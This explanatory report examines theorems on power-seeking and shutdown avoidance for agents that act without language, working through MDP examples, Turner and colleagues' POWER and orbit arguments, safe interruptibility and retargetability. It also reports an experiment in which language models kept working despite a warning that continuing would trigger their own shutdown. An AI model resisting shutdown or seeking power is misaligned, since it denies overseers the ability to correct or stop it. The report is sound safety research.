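# Power-seeking theorems and interruptibility results as arguments about AI agents that do not use language

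## Agents that act without language, and how shutdown is modelled

In this report, an action-output agent is an AI system that acts without reading or writing natural language. For example, a chess program takes in a position and outputs a move, and a warehouse robot's controller takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proved several theorems about whether agents that seek reward will avoid shutdown. These theorems describe an agent by little more than the situations it can be in, the actions it can take and the rewards it collects. The question is whether they give any reason to expect an action-output agent to resist being switched off.

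The philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from Elliott Thornley's formulation of the problem, which is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable models kept answering problems anyway in 88% to 95% of cases. Adding an instruction to comply cut that to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The experiment gave the task, the warning and the added instruction as text, which an action-output agent cannot receive,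 so predictions about how such an agent would behave near an off-switch need another basis, usually an argument about goals.

### The informal argument

The argument predates the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk Omohundro gave in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off. Omohundro meant the point to apply to any goal and any kind of system, including neural networks and theorem provers.

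Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first on Bostrom's list. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. Bostrom added that software that can copy itself need not protect any particular copy, and that the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file tax returns for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. The argument requires only that an agent have some ability to work out which actions serve its goal, and the agent need not do this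 in words.

Thorstad, in a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), points out that Bostrom's sentence joins two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will in fact pursue those things. Staying on may well help a robot move more boxes, but the robot may have other goals that count against acting to stay on. Moving rigorously from the first claim to the second requires a model of how agents choose. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested Bostrom's thesis using decision theory, drawing an agent's desires at random, and found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping the desires the agent already has.

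### A robot, two rooms and an off state

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). A robot in a building with two rooms is a small example that has all its parts. At any moment the world is in one of three *states*: the robot is in the first room, in the second room, or off. At each step the robot takes one of three *actions*: stay, cross to the other room, or power down. For every state and action, a table gives the chance of each possible next state. Suppose the door jams half the time when the robot tries to leave the first room, and the robot then stays where it was. Everything else always works. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

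Every action the model assigns to the off state leads back to the off state with certainty. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a state with this property as a *terminal state*. A room where the robot can stay as long as it likes is not terminal, because the robot can also leave.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, which is counted once for every step the robot spends there. Suppose the first room is worth 0, the second room 1 and the off state 0.6, perhaps because an idle robot saves electricity. The off state has a number because the function must cover every state. That number only sets how being off compares with the other outcomes, and doesn't represent anything the robot feels or receives.

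A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. Researchers compare policies by the total reward each can expect to earn, weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount rate* γ is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is near 0, only the next step or so matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. At γ = 1 the total can grow without limit, so researchers compare the average reward per step instead. An *optimal policy* does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and each reward function has at least one.

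If the robot starts in the first room with γ = 0.9, powering down earns 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5.4. It can instead try the door until it opens and then stay in the second room, where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Let v be the value of this second plan. After one step the robot is equally likely to be through the door or still in the first room, so v = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × v), which gives v ≈ 8.2. The optimal policy is therefore to cross. If γ is 0.2, powering down earns 0.15 and the door only 0.139, so the optimal policy is to switch off, because the second room's higher reward no longer makes up for the delay in reaching it. The optimal policy changes at γ = 1/3. Switching off is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if the second room and the off state exchange rewards, because powering down then earns 9 and the door about 4.9.

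An off state in an MDP does not by itself make shutdown avoidance optimal. For the same robot in the same building, avoiding shutdown may or may not be optimal, depending on a few numbers in the model. In their power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues fix the environment and compare how many reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal with how many do not.

### What "makes no assumption about language" means

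The totals would still be 8.2 and 5.4 if the first room were an open customer complaint, the second a settled one, the off state a closed chat session, and the actions sentences, because states and actions in an MDP are only labels. Turner and colleagues' proofs depend on this, since their central step is to swap the rewards of some states in a reward function with those of others and compare what is optimal before and after. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong work partly with a more general model, in which the agent has a history of past actions and observations instead of a single current state. An observation in that model is also only a member of a set, so it could be a camera frame or a paragraph.

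These results are neutral about language only in the sense that none of their premises mention words, so whether an agent uses language cannot invalidate a proof. For the same reason, the theorems do not by themselves account for any difference that language makes. Chatbots might turn out to be easier to switch off because an operator can explain the reason, or harder because they can argue back. Either effect would have to be included in the states, probabilities and rewards used to model the particular system.

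A theorem about avoiding an off state applies only to machines that fit its model, and an ordinary chess program does not. The program's states are positions and its actions are legal moves. Checkmate is a terminal state, but no state represents the computer losing power, and no legal move makes that more or less likely. This supports *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University that disputes the claim that a program whose goal is to win at chess becomes a threat to whatever stands in its way. Omohundro's chess *robot* differs because it can act on the room around it and, by assumption, can foresee what happens when someone tries to unplug it.

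Turner and colleagues treat the "game over" screen in Pac-Man as a terminal state. They prove that, with the game's rules fixed and future rewards undiscounted, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk straight into a ghost. This result, too, is correct for an agent without language, but it concerns death inside the game and has no bearing on whether the machine running the game is switched off.

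Turner and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps between their theorems and working systems. In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, but most real tasks hide part of it. The theorems also concern optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but grant that they have not proved that any future superintelligent agent will seek power. Their framing is reasonable, but it means that the argument, when applied to a real robot, relies on an unproven expectation.

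### Three ways to model an interruption

Researchers have modelled the off-switch in at least three ways, and some of their apparent disagreement comes from these differences.

The robot example, like the work of Turner and colleagues, treats shutdown as a state that the agent enters. Shutdown then has its own reward, and the agent's actions can make it more or less likely. Orseau and Armstrong show how this can distort an ordinary task. Their warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. Going outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5, so the robot has more incentive to stay in and sort, although the person did not intend the shutdown as feedback on its work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes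 a version on a small grid. One cell on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of trapping the agent until time runs out, and a button off the direct route disables the trap. The policy with the highest reward takes the detour to press the button.

Orseau and Armstrong's own proposal is to leave the environment alone and override the agent's actions instead. Let π be the agent's own policy, and π_INT the behaviour that the operator imposes, such as stopping all motion. Let I(h) be a number from 0 to 1 that marks whether the history h calls for an interruption, and θ a cap that keeps interruptions from being certain while the agent is still learning. The agent then takes action a with probability

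θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h).

Suppose the operator wants the two-room robot out of the second room, with I = 1 there and θ = 0.9. The robot crosses back with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows its own policy. The table of chances for the building has not changed, and the model needs no off state. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I are part of the agent and give the chance that a press of the button takes effect, not the chance that a person presses it. The robot may still learn to keep out of the second room, depending on its learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong call it *safe interruptibility* when interruptions teach an agent neither to avoid them nor to seek them.

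"Safely Interruptible Agents" presents its result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. But the paper models interruption as a temporary override, after which the agent resumes learning, whereas an agent in a terminal off state never does. Its theorems about standard learning rules in MDPs also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, and a terminal off state violates that assumption. A proof about temporary overrides therefore does not refute a proof about terminal shutdown.

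Shutdown can also be modelled as the end of an episode. Leike and colleagues run their agents in episodes of at most 100 steps, after which the board resets. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 50 and ends the episode. If shutdown cuts an episode short, it has no state or reward of its own, and the rest of the episode counts as 0. As they point out, the agent then does better by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly zero. An agent five steps from the goal would lose about 45 points if the episode ended early, while an agent walled off from the goal with 60 steps left would avoid losing 60.

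When shutdown ends the episode, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change whether the optimal policy avoids shutdown, though not in the terminal-state model. Suppose we subtract 2 from all three of the two-room robot's rewards, including the reward for being off. In the terminal-state model, the optimal policy stays the same, because every course of action loses 2 at every step for ever. If off ends the episode instead, each further step in either room becomes a loss, so the optimal policy is to power down at once. A more recent variant focuses on the length of the run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad examines, train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In Thorstad's illustration, stepping on a button extends a two-step game by three steps, and shutdown avoidance is a tendency to choose the longer game.

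This work has produced three positions on action-output agents. Turner and colleagues argue that in many environments with an off state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state, at least for an agent that discounts the future very little. Orseau and Armstrong argue that a suitable learning rule can keep an agent from learning to seek or avoid interruption, even if the agent goes on to behave optimally. Thorstad argues that, whatever the power-seeking theorems prove about reward functions, they do not show that actual agents are likely to pursue power to the catastrophic degree that arguments for existential risk require.

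## The case that most goals favour staying switched on

The rewards partly determined whether the two-room robot's optimal policy avoided the off state. In the theorems they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues count reward functions instead of examining a single one.

If the two-room robot maximises its average reward per step, it does best by going to the state with the highest reward and staying there. The rewards 0, 0.6 and 1 can be assigned to the two rooms and the off state in six ways. In four of the six, one of the rooms gets the 1, so the optimal policy keeps the robot on. Turner and colleagues prove comparisons of this kind for environments far too large to list, and for any set of rewards.

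### An example with eight states

The running example has eight states. The agent begins at a start state, where it can go left, go right or shut down. Every move in this example succeeds, though the theorems also cover moves that succeed only some of the time.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | L0, R0 or off |
| L0 | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1 or R2 |
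| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Off | Off |

The left and right sides differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 but must leave L2 after one step. The agent can also stay in L1, R1 and the off state. The off state is terminal because the agent cannot leave it.

To compare states without fixing a reward function, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by how much time the agent spends in each state when it follows that policy. The *visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s is

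f(γ) = E[e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is s itself, s₁ is the state one step later and so on, and e(s₁) is a list with a 1 for the state s₁ and a 0 for every other state. The result is a list with one number per state: the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. At γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in L1 for ever has 10 for L1 and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts in L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 has about 5.26 for L1 and 4.74 for L2. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

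A policy's value is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward of the state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore determines how well the agent can do from there under any reward function. The off state has one visit distribution, L1 has two and R1 has three. From R1, alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than both of the other options, because the agent does at least as well by settling in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution like this *dominated*, and they can ignore it in their proofs. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because the agent cannot stay in L2, so alternating is the best it can do if L2 has the higher reward.

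### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many reward functions. They write the measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the value of following an optimal policy for the reward function R from state s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1.

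Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. From the off state, every later step earns R(off), so V* − R(off) is R(off) × γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves R(off), so the off state's POWER is the average of R(off), which is 1/2. From R1, the agent's best plan is to spend every later step in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so the POWER of R1 is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. The POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can visit L2 only on every other step.

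An action *seeks* more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. This definition compares two actions and does not imply that the agent has any drive or motive. By this definition, moving to R1 seeks more POWER than moving to the off state.

The off state has low POWER because the agent cannot leave it. Turner and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of two states differs by at most 1 − γ if the agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, so an agent that could switch itself back on in one step would lose hardly any POWER by being off.

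An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described someone who can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place. They could increase their power by spending a step on an upgrade that adds the missing place, but for most destinations the best plan is to go there straight away. The same thing happens in a small environment in the paper. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Results about POWER are therefore not enough to establish what optimal policies do, and the paper has separate theorems for that.

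The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one available policy is to choose the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues offer a variant for limited agents that replaces the optimal policies with the best ones the agent knows.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER and the chance that an action is optimal both depend on the distribution D. For example, if D always gives the off state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, no state has more POWER than the off state. A result for independent uniform rewards alone would therefore have little bearing on an agent whose designers chose its rewards differently. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on any one distribution by considering what happens when the same rewards go to different states.

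The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. With eight states, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members if every reward is different, but only eight if one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by the same rearrangements, and a single reward function counts as a distribution that always yields that function.

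Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the chances that two different actions are optimal. Then f₁ is at least f₂ "for most distributions" if, in every orbit,

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂).

This sense of "most" is weaker than the ordinary one because it ignores members with f₁ = f₂ and allows equal numbers with f₁ > f₂ and f₁ < f₂. It is stricter in another respect, because it must hold in every orbit, whatever rewards the designers pick.

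Both features appear in the eight-state example when an agent that maximises average reward chooses between going left and going right. Of the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state, two make only left optimal and two make only right optimal. Under the other four, left and right are equally good. This tie satisfies the definition. If two states have reward 1, the orbit has 28 members, of which 11 favour right over left and 8 favour left over right. To show that right is ahead overall, Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse inequality fails, so in at least one orbit strictly more members favour right than left.

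These comparisons hold for two options at a time. Most members of an orbit may give the off state less POWER than L1, and most may give L1 less than R1, but these need not be the same members. According to the paper, the two results therefore don't give a single ranking of all three states that holds for most distributions.

### Swapping rewards

The proofs work without calculating any optimal policy. In the eight-state example, exchange the rewards of L0 and R0, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2. Suppose the agent did strictly better by going left before the exchange. Afterwards it can go right, follow the mirror image of its best plan on the left, and collect the same rewards in the same order. Every plan now open to it on the left mirrors a plan that was open to it on the right before, and all of those were worse. So the agent now does strictly better by going right. If R is the original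 reward function, φR is the one after the exchange, and V_left and V_right are the best values available on each side, then

V_right(φR) ≥ V_left(R) > V_right(R) ≥ V_left(φR).

The exchange maps different reward functions to different reward functions. Within each orbit, every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right.

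Going right can be optimal more often than going left, because some reward functions favour right both before and after the exchange. Suppose R2 has reward 0.9, L1 has 0.8, R1 has 0.3, L2 has 0.2 and the off state has 0.1. An agent that maximises average reward goes right and stays in R2 for 0.9 a step. After the exchange, L2 has 0.9 and L1 has 0.3, but an agent that goes left must split its time equally between them, which averages 0.6. Going right is still optimal, because the agent can now get 0.8 a step in R1. If rewards are independent and uniform, the chance of being optimal is about 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for shutting down.

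### The theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 in the paper generalises this argument. It compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s. The visit distributions available after a must contain a copy of those available after a′, where a copy means what results when some pairs of states exchange places. The proposition then has two conclusions, each with its own further condition:

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions whose rewards stay within fixed limits.
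- If the agent can get from s to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an action with the same effect, then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the reverse inequalities also fail if a allows a visit distribution that is outside the copy and not dominated at s. Going right meets all of these conditions when compared with going left, and the additional visit distribution comes from going straight to R2 and staying there. Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition also covers a robot in a room with a vase. Under most reward functions, it would be optimal not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it strictly reduces what the robot can do later.

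The proposition applies only where there is an exact copy, so it does not apply to shutdown in the example. The off state's reward begins at the next step and continues for ever, but an agent that goes left must pass through L0 first, so no plan on the left has the same pattern of visits as shutting down.

Thorstad, restating the theorems with a similar example, ranks right above left and left above shutdown at any discount rate. With the eight states above, the ranking of left above shutdown fails. A counterexample is the orbit of reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven, for an agent with γ between 0 and 1. Shutting down is optimal and going left is not for two of these functions, the ones that give 0 to L0 or L1. The reverse is true for only one, which gives 0 to the off state.

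To analyse shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward. For such an agent, early rewards make no difference, and only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run counts. A *recurrent state distribution* (RSD) is a list of those shares, found by multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. The agent in the example has six possible RSDs from the start state. It can spend all its time in L1, R1, R2 or the off state, or split it equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2.

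Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are available from the same state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- The RSDs in D and D′ have no states in common with any other RSD that is not dominated.

Then, for most distributions, an agent that maximises average reward is at least as likely to do best by ending up in D as in D′. The reverse inequality fails if D also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy. Route lengths no longer matter, so the delay at L0 is not an obstacle.

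Corollary 6.14 applies this theorem to a single state x. Suppose the agent can reach x with certainty and stay there, and can do the same with at least one other state. Then, for most distributions, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to maximise average reward as ending up in x. If there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. In the proof, D′ contains only "all the time in x" and D contains every other RSD. Exchanging x with the other state gives the required copy, and the second condition holds because no RSD is left over. The environment needs no other symmetry, so the corollary applies widely.

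### From staying put to shutting down

Corollary 6.14 holds for any state in which an agent can stay, including the off state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, a robot that maximises average reward will not stay on that exact spot forever, though it may cross it or stop there for a while on its way to something else.

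An agent cannot leave a terminal state once it enters. If the optimal policy ends somewhere else, it must avoid the terminal state completely. So when a model represents shutdown as a terminal state, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues prove this for average reward, the γ = 1 case. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for the probability that an action is optimal to future work. Their proof therefore does not fully cover an agent that discounts the future slightly, even though designers of learning systems usually set γ below 1.

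### How large the majority is

The corollary guarantees only that goals favouring shutdown are not in the majority. Their exact share can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that, besides the off state, there are k states in which the agent can stay, that it can reach each of them with certainty, and that any other long-run pattern only mixes these states. An agent that maximises average reward then settles in whichever of the k + 1 states has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(k + 1). That is 1/3 for the two-room robot, 1/11 with ten other states and 1/1000 with 999.

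If the environment also has loops through states in which the agent cannot stay, the chance that shutdown is the best plan can only fall. The eight-state example has k = 3, which would give 25%, but alternating between L1 and L2 is sometimes the best plan, so the chance is about 24%. The fraction does not depend on rewards being drawn independently. When all the long-run patterns are of the simple kind, exactly one in k + 1 members of the orbit of any reward function with no two rewards equal favours shutdown.

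By the same count, each of the other k states also has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the best place to end up, so shutdown is rare only in comparison with all of them together. The chance that shutdown is best therefore depends on how finely a model divides up the ways of staying on. If a warehouse robot can stay on in any of ten parking bays, that chance is 1/11. If the model divides each bay into a hundred spots, it falls to 1/1001, although the robot and its switch are the same.

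The count also assumes that rewards depend only on states. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that if rewards can instead depend on an agent's whole history of actions and observations, just as many goals favour one action as another in a deterministic environment. Turner and colleagues note that the count weights every reward function in an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others and designers usually try to choose good ones.

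### Pac-Man

The largest example in the paper is Pac-Man. The "game over" screen shows the final board, so each final board is a separate terminal state. In the position Turner and colleagues analyse, a player who goes left runs into a ghost and dies immediately, while going any other way leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Corollary 6.14 then implies that most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

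On AXRP, Turner explained the swap behind this result. If a goal gives its highest reward to dying to this ghost, exchanging that reward with the one for dying on level 53 creates a goal for which the agent does best by surviving until level 53. Every goal that favours dying now can be changed in this way, and there are many other endings to swap with, so more goals favour survival.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replied that policies that maximise average reward would then not necessarily tend to keep the player alive. The average reward would be the same whether the player died early or late. Filan objected that this makes such agents a poor model of how a smart agent would behave. Turner agreed, and suggested studying agents with a discount rate just below 1, for which rewards along the way still count.

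The same difficulty arises for machines, because any real robot will eventually stop working, whatever it does. If a model represents this with a single off state that every policy eventually reaches, the agent can end up nowhere else and Corollary 6.14 does not apply. The corollary applies only if the agent could stay on for ever, or at least if the model treats a long working life as endless.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

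The shutdown theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process in which the agent sees the whole state. The off state must be terminal, and the agent must be able to reach with certainty both the off state and at least two other states in which it can stay. The theorem compares reward functions within an orbit, which is the set of functions made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions make staying on the only way to maximise average reward as make shutdown the only way, and in some orbits more do.

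Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, writing, "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theorem supports this only where the agent's actions affect whether the switch works, as the chess program showed.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems include neither resources nor other agents, since anything else that acts in the environment is part of the fixed probabilities of moving between states. They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. On AXRP, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to a constant. In these games, the players' combined power is at least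 that constant, and equals it exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others. Turner had no formal result for situations in which everyone can gain, which include most of the cases in which people expect AI to be useful.

The later *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power and instrumental convergence similarly, but for finite decision trees in which a goal can assign any value to each final outcome. It adds that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so convergence does not help predict what the agent will do. It argues that such results predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Avoiding an off-switch is a much more modest step than gaining such power, and the 2021 theorems support it better than they support the conjecture about resources.

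Turner has been cautious about how much the theorems show. In the AXRP interview, Turner said the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI systems, because it assumes optimal policies and full observation. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the theory, and called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner mainly criticised the post for giving an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to later theorems that do not require optimal policies.

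## The case extended to agents that are trained

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It keeps the method of swapping rewards but applies it to any procedure that turns a set of numbers into a choice. Such a procedure can be a formula, a random draw or an entire training run.

### Retargetability

Their main example reduces Pac-Man to three possible endings. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and finish by eating either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player's goal gives these endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

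| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Chance of dying if the player picks at random among endings worth at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 1/2 |

A player who picks the best ending dies under the first and fourth goals. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each of these goals into one that favours survival, and the four resulting goals are all different. The player therefore survives under four of the six goals.

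To generalise this, let θ stand for the settings of a decision procedure, such as the three utilities, and let f(A | θ) be the chance that the procedure picks an outcome in the set A. Here A contains only the ghost and B contains the two fruits. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some rearrangement φ of the settings reverses every preference for A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

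It is retargetable n times over if n different rearrangements do this, produce only settings the model allows, and never produce the same settings as one another, even when they start from different members of an orbit.

Theorem 3.6 then gives, for every orbit,

(number of members with f(B) > f(A)) ≥ n × (number of members with f(A) > f(B)).

The proof works by counting. Each member that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two members share a partner, so at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2, and four goals favour survival while two favour death. Turner and colleagues used "most" in 2021 to mean the case n = 1.

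B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, counting members that favour neither set on the side of B. For the eight-state example, Turner and Tadepalli get n = 3, because the agent can stay in three states besides the off state. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal, by average reward, for at least three-quarters of every orbit. The 2021 paper left open whether more options always guarantee a larger majority, and this result shows that they do.

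### Choosers that do not optimise

Theorem 3.6 can also apply to procedures that do not pick the best outcome. The last column of the table describes a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any outcome above a threshold. It favours survival under two of the six goals and is evenly split between survival and death under the other four. An agent that picks the worst ending dies under only two goals. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for agents that usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, and for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them.

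A player who ignores utilities and picks one of the three endings at random also meets the condition. This player survives with probability 2/3 whatever the settings, so there is never a preference for death to reverse, and the condition holds trivially. A program that always eats the cherry meets it for the same reason, even though changing its settings has no effect. A program that always runs into the ghost fails, because it always favours death and no change to its settings can reverse that.

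The theorem is therefore broad partly because its condition is easy to meet. The random player meets it only because the model contains two fruits and one ghost. The condition also excludes some machines that matter in practice. If a robot's controller always powers down on a certain signal, whatever rewards its designers used, the theorem does not cover its response to that signal, just as it does not cover the program that always runs into the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli list decision-making that is not retargetable among the cases their results do not cover.

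### Training as a decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to trained agents by treating training itself as the procedure. The settings θ are the rewards the designers choose. Training turns these rewards into a policy, possibly with some randomness, which then acts. So f(A | θ) is the chance that training with rewards θ produces an agent that ends up in A. Retargetability is a property of the training process, while seeking power is a property of the resulting policy.

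The theorem requires only that rewards affect what training produces. It does not assume that a trained agent pursues the reward it received in training, an assumption Turner came to regard as a mistake. But applying the theorem now requires showing that swapping rewards changes what training produces, and nobody can calculate that for most learning algorithms.

Turner and Tadepalli work through the problem for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player can move in four directions or jump. The game is hard for learning algorithms because points are rare.

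The argument begins with the first move alone. A simple learner tries moves 100 times and then settles on the one that earned the most. It explores on a fraction ε of its tries and otherwise repeats the move that has looked best so far. Each move always earns the same reward, so the learner needs to try the best move only once. The chance of this is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, or about 99.4% if ε is 0.2. Swapping the reward for "down" with the reward for any of the other four moves therefore almost always changes what the learner learns. This gives n = 4, so at least four times as many reward assignments lead the learner to one of the other moves as lead it to "down".

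That result concerns moves, and a result about outcomes can point the opposite way. Suppose the player will die unless its first move is down. If changing the rewards can redirect a procedure among first moves, the procedure will tend to choose one of the other four and die. If changing the rewards can instead redirect it among places where the game might end, it will tend to go down and live. A prediction that an action-output agent will avoid shutdown therefore requires that changes in reward can redirect the agent among distant outcomes, not just among motor commands. Random moves likewise need not lead to random outcomes, just as turning a steering wheel at random does not take a car to a random destination.

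### DQN and Go-Explore

Turner and Tadepalli then ask whether an agent will leave the first room of the temple within 1,000 steps. They first consider rewards that depend only on the final screen. Far more screens are possible after leaving than before, because the player can be in other rooms and hold other items. For an agent that always reaches the screen with the highest reward, n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. If the reward is instead a fixed number of points for each type of item, they derive a factor of 3, because the first room contains only a key and the other three types of item are elsewhere.

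Real learning algorithms have to find those screens first. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, scores zero in this game because it never picks up the first key. Every other item lies behind a door that the key opens. DQN therefore receives no reward in training and learns the same behaviour however many points each item is worth, so changing the item rewards cannot make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from other researchers' published scores and did not train any agents themselves.

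A more capable algorithm might explore three rooms beyond the first and find a sword. If it learns to stay in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards makes it go to the sword instead, so it is retargetable away from the first room. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more widely and can return to what it has found, should be even easier to retarget. But Turner and Tadepalli write only that it is "probably" good at exploring with rewards this sparse.

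"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates from its examples that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that more capable training will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power. The paper argues that the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were not dangerous in this way because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. It predicts that once training can teach such sequences, most reward settings will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

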